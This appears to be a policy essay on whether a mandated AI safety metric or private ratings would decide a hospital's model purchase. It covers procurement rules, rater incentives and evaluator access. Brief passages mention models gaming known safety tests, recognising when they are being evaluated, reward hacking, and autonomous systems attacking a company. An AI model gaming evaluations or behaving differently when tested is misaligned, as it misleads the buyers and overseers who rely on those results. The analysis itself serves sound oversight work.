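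With *r* at 0.5, players gave the shared hint an average weight of between 0.52 and 0.59, depending on the sessions and the stage of play. This was clearly less than two thirds, and it did not move closer with practice. Even when players earned money only by matching their partners, they gave their private hints about a fifth of the weight in the later rounds. Players did favour the shared hint, but at *r* = 0.5 the effect would be too weak to change our hospital's purchase.

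Giving a mandated metric more weight would not necessarily help buyers. When everyone relies on the same signal, its errors affect everyone at once. Morris and Shin show that making a public signal slightly more accurate can leave people worse off overall, because they shift more weight to it than the improvement justifies. Under their formula, this can happen only if the public signal is less than one eighth as precise as people's private information. The economist Lars Svensson has argued that public information is seldom that poor. A first attempt at an AI safety metric might be that poor if it measured something far from what buyers need.

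The model has a more serious weakness as evidence that a government metric would prevail, because a private rating can be just as public. Morris and Shin call a signal public if everyone sees it and knows that everyone else sees it, which is as true of a rating on a free website as of an official score. If both are equally visible, the model divides the weight between them in proportion to their precision, whatever the value of *r*. Coordination then gives buyers a reason to prefer either published score to their own trials, but not to prefer the government's score to the rater's.

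Buyers' wish to act alike helps the mandated metric only if they expect one another to use it. It seems plausible that they would, since several private raters would divide buyers' attention while the government published one number for everybody. But if hospitals had already spent years choosing models by Gray Swan's tracker when the mandate arrived, the wish to act alike would favour Gray Swan.

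### A choice that the buyer can defend

If the hospital buys Model A and a wrong dose in a discharge note harms a patient, the manager who chose the model can point out that it scored well above average on the government's measure. A manager who had bought Model B would have to explain why the hospital trusted a private rater over a below-average official score. The mandated metric could therefore decide the purchase even if the manager thinks the private rater is right.

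Many managers admit to making choices of this kind. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They called a decision defensive if the manager passed over the best option for the organisation in favour of one that protected the manager from possible blame. On average, managers said that 2.5 of their 10 most important decisions in the previous year had been defensive, and 80 per cent reported at least one. Defensive decisions were more common in teams that looked for someone to blame after a failure. The researchers think the true figures are probably higher, because senior managers who feared embarrassing answers could decline to pass the survey on to their staff.

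A later experiment supports the link with blame. Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with uncertainty*, gave workplace scenarios to 315 managers in a large organisation. The managers made more defensive decisions when the scenario combined a leader who lacked authenticity with low psychological safety, meaning that people feared the consequences of admitting mistakes. An authentic leader made up for the lack of psychological safety. By the same reasoning, two hospitals that see identical scores might buy different models because one punishes mistakes more harshly.

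These studies show that managers protect themselves, but not which score would protect an AI buyer, which depends on who will judge the decision. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which professionals from several advertising agencies gave their own opinions of 12 advertisements, then saw research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. The researcher told some of them to expect to justify their predictions. This led research and account staff, whose supervisors favour numbers, to give the data more weight, and creative staff, whose supervisors favour personal judgement, to give it less. It also made people more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate.

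Similarly, within one hospital, a purchasing manager who answers to the finance director might cite the official score, while a security manager who answers to other security specialists might cite FAR.AI. If the two have to agree on a model, holding both accountable could make their disagreement harder to resolve. The official score is safer to cite only when the people a manager answers to respect it more than the alternatives.

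Public purchasers may also fear legal trouble less than the argument assumes. Tukiainen and co-authors asked more than 900 procurement officials in Finland and Germany to choose between hypothetical tender outcomes. The officials cared a lot about avoiding suppliers that had performed badly before, and little about the risk of litigation. They also reported having substantial discretion and no important incentives, so a bad purchase may have had little effect on them personally.

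Buyers may avoid a supplier with a bad record to protect themselves, since a second failure would be hard to explain. But they can learn about a bad record from a private rater as easily as from a government. EconPol's *Procurement Officials Aim to Avoid Bidders with Bad Reputation* adds that contracting authorities see overly rigid regulation as the biggest threat to good purchasing, because it limits their discretion. Officials who hold that view might resent a mandated score and look for reasons to disregard it, unless the purchasing rules required them to use it.

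## The case that private ratings would keep their weight

A hospital that cares mainly about its patients would weigh each score by how well it distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. If almost every model passes the official test, including most of the unsafe ones, a pass is little evidence of safety, and a bad grade from a competent private rater could count for much more.

### What a pass is worth

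In a hypothetical market, 80 per cent of models are safe for drafting discharge notes. The official test passes 98 per cent of the safe models and 90 per cent of the unsafe ones. A private rater gives a bad grade to 10 per cent of the safe models and 60 per cent of the unsafe ones. A hospital knows these rates but not which models are safe.

Of 10,000 such models, 8,000 are safe and 2,000 are not. The official test passes 7,840 of the safe models and 1,800 of the unsafe ones, so about 81 per cent of the models that pass are safe. Without any test, the hospital would have put the chance that a model is safe at 80 per cent.

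Of the models that pass the official test, the private rater gives bad grades to 784 safe ones and 1,080 unsafe ones. A model with a pass and a bad grade therefore has about a 42 per cent chance of being safe (784 in 1,864). The official test fails 160 safe models and 200 unsafe ones, and the rater gives good grades to 144 of the safe ones and 80 of the unsafe ones. A model with a fail and a good grade therefore has about a 64 per cent chance of being safe (144 in 224).

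| Official test | Private grade | Safe models | Unsafe models | Chance that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Good | 7,056 | 720 | 91% |
| Pass | Bad | 784 | 1,080 | 42% |
| Fail | Good | 144 | 80 | 64% |
| Fail | Bad | 16 | 120 | 12% |

If a hospital must choose between a model that passed the mandated metric but has a poor private rating and one that failed the metric but has a good private rating, it should buy the one with the good rating.

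The hospital still cannot ignore an official fail, which on its own lowers the chance that a model is safe from 80 to 44 per cent. Unsafe models are five times as likely as safe ones to fail the official test and six times as likely to get a bad grade, so a fail is almost as strong a sign of danger as a bad grade. A good grade is a stronger sign of safety than a pass, because safe models are 2.25 times as likely as unsafe ones to get a good grade but only 1.09 times as likely to pass.

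The conclusion also depends on how lax the official test is. If the test passed 70 per cent of unsafe models instead of 90, a model with a pass and a bad private grade would have a 48 per cent chance of being safe, and one with a fail and a good private grade would have a 37.5 per cent chance. The hospital should then follow the official result, as it should whenever the official test catches more than about 22 per cent of unsafe models. The private rater catches 60 per cent, but it also gives bad grades to many more safe models than the official test fails. An official test can therefore miss most unsafe models and still be the better one to follow, provided it hardly ever fails a safe one.

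A mandated test may be lax, since a government may hesitate to set a standard that most of the industry would fail, and developers can train their models to do well on a test they know. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it, and that researchers have repeatedly found AI tests easy to game. Official tests may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release misses dangers that arise while the developer is using it internally. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it sells its expertise as an outside evaluator. Most of these weaknesses also affect private tests.

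A mandated metric would also usually be more informative than a pass, since Model A with a score of 80 and Model B with a score of 60 would both pass if the pass mark were 50. The example applies best to a metric that buyers use only as a minimum requirement, or one on which nearly all models score similarly.

In practice, the hospital would have to guess the rates in the example. To estimate them, somebody would have to follow many models after purchase and record which ones caused harm.

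### When both scores share the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that, among unsafe models, those that pass the official test are just as likely to get a bad private grade as those that fail, and that the same holds among safe models. If this assumption is false, the hospital can't combine the rates as the example does.

This problem has little effect on the 42 per cent figure, because the official test passes so many models that the overlap between passes and bad grades can't vary much. If the overall rates stay the same, between 8 and 10 per cent of safe models and between 50 and 60 per cent of unsafe models must have both a pass and a bad grade. The chance that a model with this combination is safe therefore stays between 35 and 44 per cent, however the two results are related.

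The 64 per cent figure is much more fragile, because so few models fail. Suppose that the safe models that fail the official test have some quirk that also lowers their private grades, so that only 40 per cent of them get good grades, the same share as among unsafe models. A good grade then doesn't change the chance that a failed model is safe, which stays at 44 per cent. There is still a strong case for letting the private rating override an official pass, but the case for letting it override a fail depends on the rater making different mistakes from the government.

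Raters may well make the same mistakes if they use the same tests. Artificial Analysis builds its safety index from four public evaluations and one of its own, and a government could adopt some of the same public evaluations for its metric. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three underlying traits explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is and how it handles harm that depends on context. A buyer who consults all eight benchmarks may therefore get much less than eight separate pieces of evidence.

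A buyer who finds that two private raters agree has the same problem. For a model that passed, a second bad grade from an independent, equally accurate rater would lower the chance in the example from 42 to 11 per cent. If the second rater had only rerun the first one's tests, the chance would stay at 42 per cent. Test recognition, a model's ability to tell that it is being evaluated, could also mislead the government and every private rater at once.

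### Wider coverage and faster revision

Even an accurate official metric might leave out the risk that a particular buyer cares about. Gray Swan covers nine risk areas and publishes a separate report for each model. Its 18 November 2026 report on Google's Gemini 4 Neon gives eight results, including an attacker's chance of getting past the safeguards in one attempt, which was 5.7 per cent for chemical misuse and 6.2 per cent for biological misuse. A hospital might care more about the report's result for cheating on ordinary tasks, which a government metric designed around weapons would omit.

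Private raters can also add a new test without a change in the law. This helps most when models change quickly, but not every rater takes advantage of it, as the age of the Future of Life Institute's grades shows. Frequent changes to the tests also make it harder to compare a model tested in March with one tested in November, and being able to make such comparisons is one of the main attractions of an official standard.

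Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) make a similar case against standardising ESG ratings, which disagree widely. In *The Signal in the Noise*, they argue that a standard rating would "set in stone an imperfect measure". Companies would learn to manipulate it, and raters would have little reason to look for a better one. For example, if regulators judged a company's treatment of disadvantaged groups by those groups' share of management jobs, the company could reach the target share and go on mistreating them.

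They also argue that no single way of combining scores on different issues can suit everyone. Suppose a company scores 60 for its treatment of women and 20 for its treatment of LGBTQ+ people, for an average of 40. It could keep that average by treating women worse and LGBTQ+ people slightly better, which most people would find unacceptable. An average of AI safety results would allow similar trades, such as weaker protection against self-harm in exchange for stronger protection against hacking.

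Berg and colleagues nevertheless found useful information in ESG ratings. They treated each rating as a mixture of a company's true performance and noise, and used other agencies' ratings to isolate what the raters had in common. Noise made up more than 60 per cent of a rating. After they corrected for it, the estimated relationship between ratings and share returns more than doubled and became statistically significant. Researchers could try the same method on AI ratings without waiting for harm to occur. But it relies on raters making independent errors, and the overlap among safety benchmarks suggests that some of what AI raters have in common could be error.

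Their argument against a mandated metric is weaker than it first appears. A government can require a common metric without stopping private raters from publishing their own, and Berg and colleagues themselves want governments to standardise the data that companies disclose. Raters would then compete on how they interpret the same facts, and their remaining disagreements would be matters of opinion. An AI law on this model might require every developer to publish its refusal rates on a common set of requests, and leave raters to decide how much each kind of refusal matters. The metric would entrench an imperfect measure only if buyers treated it as conclusive or purchasing rules made it so.

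### Developers who choose their raters

The example also assumes that the rater is honest and that the hospital sees the rater's grade, good or bad. Both assumptions are doubtful when developers pay for ratings. A rater that depends on developers' fees has a reason to be lenient, since a developer that gets a bad grade can hire another rater.

Even when raters are honest, buyers can see an inflated score if a developer gets two ratings and publishes only the higher one. In a 2009 model of credit ratings, *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed that this effect is stronger for complex assets. Raters mostly agree about simple assets, so the seller gains little by shopping around, but their ratings of complex assets differ more, and the highest is more likely to be too high. More competition among raters makes the problem worse, because it gives the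 seller more ratings to choose from.

AI models are complex, and their raters already disagree. In the example, suppose a developer privately asks two equally accurate, independent raters for a grade and publishes the better one. An unsafe model now shows a good grade 64 per cent of the time, up from 40 with one rater, because it shows a bad grade only if both raters catch it. A good grade then raises the chance that a model with an official fail is safe from 44 to only 55 per cent. With three raters, that chance is about 50 per cent. With five, it is about 46 per cent, so a good grade picked from five is about as uninformative as the official pass.

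Unsolicited bad grades don't have this problem, so private ratings should keep more weight when they warn against a model the government has passed than when they praise one it has failed. A buyer who can't tell whether a grade was solicited should be more cautious about praise than about criticism.

Some evaluators take no money from developers. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that METR has said it takes no funding from frontier laboratories. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Few raters may be able to raise that much from donors. An evaluator that refuses a developer's money may also still need the developer's permission to do the work.

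### Evaluators who need access

An outsider can send prompts to a released model, but only the developer can show how it trained the model or how the model behaved before release. Access to this information became a public dispute in September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Altman said the evaluators would have "employee-like access".

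On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and the same access as a company's highly privileged employees. No payment should depend on the findings, and evaluators should be confident of keeping their funding if they criticise the company. The signatories included the heads of Artificial Analysis and FAR.AI, which both publish ratings. The letter also says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine, and raters who sell private tests to developers might not meet that condition.

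Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives had the opposite worry, that evaluators were already too close to the companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack was married to a man who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR, whose staff took part in the investigation, replied that he joined after the investigation ended. People in the field also point out that the field is small and that former lab employees are well qualified to test models.

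OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. They would give developers time to fix problems before evaluators published them, and would let developers ask for redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay can protect the public if a finding would help attackers. But during the delay, a buyer might choose a model with a serious fault that its developer knows about and the evaluator cannot yet disclose.

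The two companies then took different approaches. Anthropic gave METR employee-like access and said in October that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the organisation's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks to study OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant further access. It can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

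Transluce also has some protection. It takes no payment, keeps editorial control and will publish which access requests OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) bar OpenAI from demanding a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently.

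Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

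These arrangements give buyers a reason to discount favourable findings from evaluators inside a company. Transluce hopes to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, on terms not yet settled, so it has something to lose by offending OpenAI. This is a conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that Transluce would soften a report. Raters such as FAR.AI and Gray Swan have less to lose because they can test released models from outside, though this gives them less information. A hospital might reasonably trust them on how easily a stranger can misuse a model, and rely on METR or Apollo Research for evidence about how a developer trained it.

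### Supervising the raters

Governments can respond to these objections by supervising raters instead of replacing them. The EU has done this for ESG ratings. Regulation 2024/3005 requires firms that sell these ratings in the EU to be authorised, or to use another legal route such as recognition for foreign raters, and the European Securities and Markets Authority supervises them. Raters must disclose information about their methods and manage conflicts of interest, and the law restricts which other services, such as consulting, the same company may sell. It does not prescribe a rating method, and it forbids public authorities to interfere with a rating's content. The regulation set 2 July 2026 as the date it would start to apply, so there has been little time to see whether ratings have improved.

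Supervision might also make buyers trust ratings too much. Before the EU adopted the law, Gargantini and Siri (2022), in *Information Intermediaries and Sustainability*, advised it not to copy the rules for credit ratings, because ESG ratings often involve more subjective judgement. They worried that official authorisation could itself mislead investors, and recommended starting with disclosure. A hospital could similarly mistake an AI rater's government licence for proof that the rater's grades were accurate.

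Britain has moved more cautiously. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered certifying assessors' methods and accrediting their firms, but judged the market too immature for either to work fully. Standards are still developing, so a certificate could imply a consensus that doesn't exist, and a certified firm would find it harder to update its methods. The government chose to start with the people who carry out assessments. It planned a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and an £11 million fund for new ways to assess AI. A consortium would also map what information assessors need from the companies they examine. That could eventually help with the problem of access, but none of these measures gives a hospital an official list of competent model raters.

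The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a more direct remedy for rating shopping: a US federal body that would accredit auditors, fund them through industry fees and assign them to developers. A developer could then not pick the most lenient auditor. In the hypothetical market, a good grade from a single assigned rater would again raise the chance for a model with an official fail to 64 per cent, provided the developer could not commission several grades and hide the rest.

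The proposal favors supervised private auditors partly on the expectation that recent Supreme Court decisions will expose federal agencies to more political influence. If that is right, buyers might also trust an agency-run metric less. But the clearinghouse would face some of the same pressure. Its fee scheme would also be voluntary, and developers that expected a bad audit would have the most reason to stay out.

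## The case that purchasing rules and liability would decide

Both cases so far assume that buyers decide how far to believe each score. Formal purchasing rules often take that decision away from them. A public hospital that buys through a formal tender usually has to announce its criteria before suppliers bid, and then apply them as written. The effect of a score therefore depends on those rules. If suppliers who fail a test can't bid, they lose the contract even if everyone distrusts the test. An excellent private rating won't help a supplier if the tender gives no marks for it.

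### Where a score can enter a tender

A buyer running a tender first decides which bids are eligible. A mandated metric suits this step because every developer in scope has a score. Most private ratings cover too few models to work well here. FAR.AI launched its leaderboard with four models, so a hospital that required a minimum score on it would have excluded almost every model on the market, however safe.

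Under the EU's 2014 directive on public procurement, public buyers may demand a particular label only if its criteria are objective and any interested supplier can obtain it, and they must accept equivalent labels. A safety rating is not quite a label in this sense, but a public hospital that required a rating from one private rater would probably have to accept comparable tests from others.

Buyers then mark the remaining bids against their published criteria. They can give the mandated metric or the private rating a fixed share of the marks, or have an expert panel read a private rater's report before marking a broader criterion such as "safety and security". The contract normally goes to the bid with the most marks, though some buyers require a senior official's approval before they sign.

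The contract can also oblige the supplier to keep the model above a given score, and let the hospital withhold payment if a new version falls below it. A private rater that tests every release may be more useful here than an official metric that developers publish once a year. At renewal, the hospital can apply new criteria, including a metric that did not exist when it first bought the model.

### One tender, two winners

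Suppose our hospital puts its discharge-note contract out to tender. It offers 40 marks for writing quality, 30 for price, 20 for the mandated metric and 10 for the private rating. Models A and B still cost the same and write equally well. On either safety measure, a score of 80 out of 100 earns 80 per cent of the available marks.

| Criterion | Marks available | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
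| Writing quality | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| Price | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Mandated metric (A 80, B 60) | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Private rating (A 40, B 90) | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 82 | 83 |

Model B wins by one mark. If the hospital instead requires a minimum score of 70 on the metric, Model A wins.

When the metric carries 20 per cent of the marks, Model A's 20-point lead on it is worth four marks. Model B's 50-point lead on the private rating is also worth four marks if that rating carries 8 per cent, so Model B overtakes Model A at any higher weight.

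Model B could even win a tender that ignored private ratings. Suppose the hospital moves the 10 marks for those ratings to writing quality, gives the cheapest bid all 30 marks for price and gives more expensive bids proportionally fewer. A 14 per cent discount would then earn Model B 4.2 more marks for price than its rival, enough to make up for its worse official score. No discount would help if the hospital instead required a minimum official score and Model B fell below it.

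The employee who writes the purchasing criteria may therefore settle the conflict months before anyone compares the two scores. That employee may have no opinion about which score is right, and may have copied the criteria from an earlier tender.

### What US agencies must ask for

The US government has no mandated safety metric, but it has started to attach consequences to how AI models behave. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal purchasing policy, issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It requires agencies to write two principles into new contracts for large language models. A model must be truthful when users ask for facts, and it must be politically neutral. A model could satisfy both and still be easy to jailbreak.

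Agencies must request four things from a vendor: an acceptable use policy, a card describing the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. The cards often include benchmark scores. An agency that wants more assurance can also ask for the vendor's own bias test results and its scores for honesty or accuracy. OMB does not name a test or set a minimum score, so vendors can submit results from different benchmarks.

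The consequences of a breach are much more firmly defined than the measurements. OMB tells agencies to make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. Agencies can also use vendors' documents to compare bids, but only on factors they listed when they invited offers.

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that this lets vendors evaluate themselves. An earlier OMB memorandum, from April 2025, required independent evaluation of AI purchases, but M-26-04 does not mention it. The AI industry also wrote many of the benchmarks that vendors report.

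M-26-04 applies less strictly to models that agencies already use. Agencies must change existing contracts only where practicable, and before extending them at the latest. According to Hickok, xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply its Grok model to agencies, so the contract's terms might not change until about March 2027. The memorandum lapses on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. If Congress mandated a safety metric after that date, it could not rely on M-26-04 to give the metric force in federal purchasing.

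The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, turns the principles into a more detailed procedure. Tenders should include minimum thresholds for accuracy and performance, which bids must meet, and criteria for scoring how well suppliers manage risk. High-impact AI, such as a system that informs decisions about health or credit, needs the written agreement of the department's chief AI officer before the award. That officer could presumably refuse after reading a damning private report, even if the tender did not score private ratings.

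After the award, the contractor must test its system for bias using government-approved test suites and check every year that the system still complies. If the contractor does not fix a serious breach in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system and record the failure in the contractor's past-performance evaluation. Tukiainen and co-authors found that procurement officials try hard to avoid suppliers with bad records, so a developer could lose several later contracts because of one adverse finding. The letter does not yet apply to management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

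A newer clause, which the General Services Administration (GSA) brought into effect on 19 October, lets agencies act directly on official tests. Will (2026) describes its terms in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government may run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's safeguards. If the government terminates an order for cause, the contractor can owe decommissioning costs of up to 25 per cent of the order's value. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, the clause overrides a contractor's terms of service where the two conflict.

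A bad result in one of these assessments could therefore end a developer's sales to an agency within days, whatever grade a private rater had given. But the government chooses what to assess and could test two models differently, and our hospital might never learn the results.

In March 2026, GSA also signed an agreement with CAISI, the government testing centre now called CAISSI, to support USAi, GSA's platform where federal agencies can try out and adopt AI models. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the centre will help develop methods for assessing models before deployment and tools for measuring their performance afterwards. GSA expects help with selecting and interpreting benchmarks and with testing models in real federal work. The two bodies will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

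The agreement covers methods, and neither body announced a public score or a pass mark. GSA could select benchmarks from private organisations. If GSA put Gray Swan's reward hacking test on a checklist that agencies had to follow, the test would gain official weight without a new law. An official metric missing from the checklist might then affect federal purchases less than Gray Swan's test.

Governments can also exclude a supplier for reasons unrelated to its safety score. Anthropic has the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, but that did not prevent its exclusion after it fell out with the Department of Defense over how the department could use its model. All federal agencies were then ordered to stop using the company's technology, according to the law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic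 Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that a federal appeals court has backed the department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain.

### The EU's gate for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act requires developers to complete a conformity assessment before they can sell a high-risk system in the EU, such as one that screens job applicants, to check that it meets the Act's requirements. For seven of the eight areas of high-risk use that the Act lists, the developer does this assessment itself, under the rule that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 43*. The developer confirms that its quality management system complies, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements and verifies that it designed the system as documented. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* has the full procedure.

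Some other systems, including some for biometric identification, need an assessment by a notified body. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has designated to do these assessments. Developers can usually choose their notified body, so they might look for a lenient one, as they might with a private rater.

An amendment the EU adopted in July 2026 changes this for some systems, including many products whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. The EU's AI Office becomes responsible for any outside assessment these systems need. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Commission delegates the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. It can withdraw the delegation immediately if they do the work badly. Developers still pay the notified bodies directly. A private assessor's decision can thus keep a product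 off the EU market, which no current AI safety rating can do.

The assessment produces only a pass or a fail, and every high-risk system lawfully on sale will have passed. A buyer comparing two of these systems needs another way to rank them, so the Act could increase the weight of private ratings in that choice.

Buyers will have to wait for most of this, because the rules for high-risk systems, due to apply from 2 August 2026, have been delayed. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the Council of the EU. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment attributes much of the difficulty to late technical standards and late arrangements for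 assessment in member states.

The gate might not apply to our hospital's model. The amended law's definition of a safety component excludes functions that only assist users or make a service more efficient. A model that only drafts discharge notes could fit that description, but one that recommends doses would be harder to exclude.

### When the law gave private ratings their force

The strongest precedent for this position comes from finance, where the law gave private ratings legal force. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. In 1936 US regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the recognised rating manuals classed as speculative. From 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used the ratings of agencies it recognised to set how much capital brokers had to hold. Other regulators adopted similar rules for other investors.

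Such rules make a rating valuable even to an investor who does not believe it. Suppose an insurer must hold €2 of capital for every €100 of highly rated bonds and €8 for every €100 of poorly rated ones, and capital costs it 10 per cent a year. A high rating then saves the insurer €0.60 a year on each €100, so it would accept an interest rate up to 0.6 percentage points lower on a highly rated bond, even if it thought the two kinds of bond were equally risky.

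Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan (2010) measured this effect in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* The SEC recognised a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service, in February 2003. Dominion had already been rating bonds, so recognition changed the legal status of its ratings much more than the information in them. Afterwards, bond yields moved in the direction of Dominion's ratings. A rating one notch better than the other agencies' was associated with borrowing costs about 0.39 percentage points lower. The effect was larger near the boundary of investment grade, the level below which many rules restrict investors. The effect came from bonds that Dominion rated higher than the other agencies did, as one would expect if investors cared more about being allowed to hold a bond than about Dominion's opinion of it.

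Financial rules also settle conflicts between raters. Under a common rule for US insurers, a bond with two ratings takes the lower one, and a bond with three takes the middle one. If Moody's rates a bond just above the cutoff for investment grade and Standard & Poor's rates it just below, the bond doesn't count as investment grade. If Fitch then rates it above the cutoff, it does. In *Tiebreaker* (2012), Dion Bongaerts, Martijn Cremers and William Goetzmann found that Fitch's ratings mattered mainly in these cases and added little information about the risk of default.

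A hospital could adopt a similar rule and judge each AI model by the lower of its official and private scores. If the two scales were comparable, Model A would count as 40, its private score, and Model B as 60, its official score, so the hospital would buy Model B.

Giving a rating legal force can also make it less informative. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Christian Opp, Marcus Opp and Milton Harris, 2013) models an agency that sells ratings to borrowers and decides how much to spend on investigating them. Without regulation, an agency that gave every borrower a high rating would have nothing to sell, because investors understand its incentives and would ignore its ratings. When a high rating also brings a regulatory advantage, borrowers will pay for it even if it is uninformative.

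In the model, a small advantage can make ratings either more or less informative, depending on conditions such as the mix of good and bad borrowers, but it always increases the volume of highly rated bonds. If the advantage is large enough, the agency stops investigating and inflates its ratings. A rule that public hospitals could buy only AI models with at least a B from an approved rater might have the same result if developers paid the raters. A mandated metric removes that particular incentive where a public laboratory does the testing, but not where developers score themselves.

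After the financial crisis, Congress concluded that regulators had relied too much on credit rating agencies. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and use other standards of creditworthiness. The SEC was still removing some of these references in 2023. The instruction did not cover state insurance regulators, who continued to use ratings. If purchasing rules gave an AI safety score similar weight, governments could take just as long to remove it after it became unreliable.

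### What AI buyers consult

Rules like these matter most when buyers can't judge the scores themselves. Research on AI buyers suggests that many can't, but it consists mainly of interviews and workshops. Nobody appears to have asked buyers to choose between an official score and a private rating when the two conflict.

*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 interviews, some with groups, held across government and industry between August and October 2025. Organisations with more expertise tended to test AI systems themselves, while those with less relied on contractors. Interviewees distrusted suppliers' claims about the safety of their own systems and compared the suppliers to pupils marking their own homework. Buyers also struggled to tell which assessors were good, because assessors had no certificates of their own,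 and often adapted in-house checks instead. If a mandated metric and a private rating disagreed, a buyer able to test the system itself might follow neither.

Public bodies sometimes combine official and private testing. The police sent their facial recognition system to the National Physical Laboratory for tests of accuracy and bias, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company. One official wanted outside companies to test against criteria and thresholds set by the government, which would then validate the result. Karner and colleagues also heard that some people assume every system an organisation buys has already passed a safety check. People who assume this would probably never look for a private rating of a product on an approved list.

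Older evidence suggests why buyers might welcome a mandated metric. Sanchez-Graells's *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?* describes workshops that UK regulators held in autumn 2022 with 23 buyers and vendors of algorithmic systems. Vendors could quote a flattering measure and leave out worse ones, and not all buyers knew which measures were relevant. Some vendors complained that their competitors won contracts this way. There were no common measures, and buyers wanted to see results on a range of measures.

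Sanchez-Graells concludes that public buyers have too little expertise to regulate AI through their contracts. He wants legislation to set minimum requirements that buyers could incorporate into contracts by reference. A mandated metric would be easy to incorporate this way, and buyers could require a minimum score without understanding the test.

Hickok interviewed more than 20 public procurement professionals, who all wanted independent evaluations of AI and disclosure of its risks before purchase. Either a public laboratory or an independent private rater could meet that demand, so it does not clearly favour the government. Hickok's organisation campaigns for stricter purchasing rules, however, and interviewees may say they value independent evidence without using it when they buy.

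### Courts and insurers

A private hospital can set its own purchasing criteria, but it still has to consider who would pay if a wrong dose in a discharge note harmed a patient. A manager might cite an official score as a defence, but a court would not necessarily accept it. In US negligence law, breaking a safety statute can be enough to prove negligence. Complying with one usually helps a defendant but does not rule out a finding of negligence.

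A law that only requires developers to publish a score sets no minimum score for the hospital to violate. If the hospital bought Model B, a patient's lawyer could cite the official score of 60 as evidence that it knew of a possible danger. If it bought Model A, the lawyer could make the same argument from the private rating of 40. A written record of why the hospital preferred one score, perhaps with results from its own trial, may protect it better than a policy of always following the official score.

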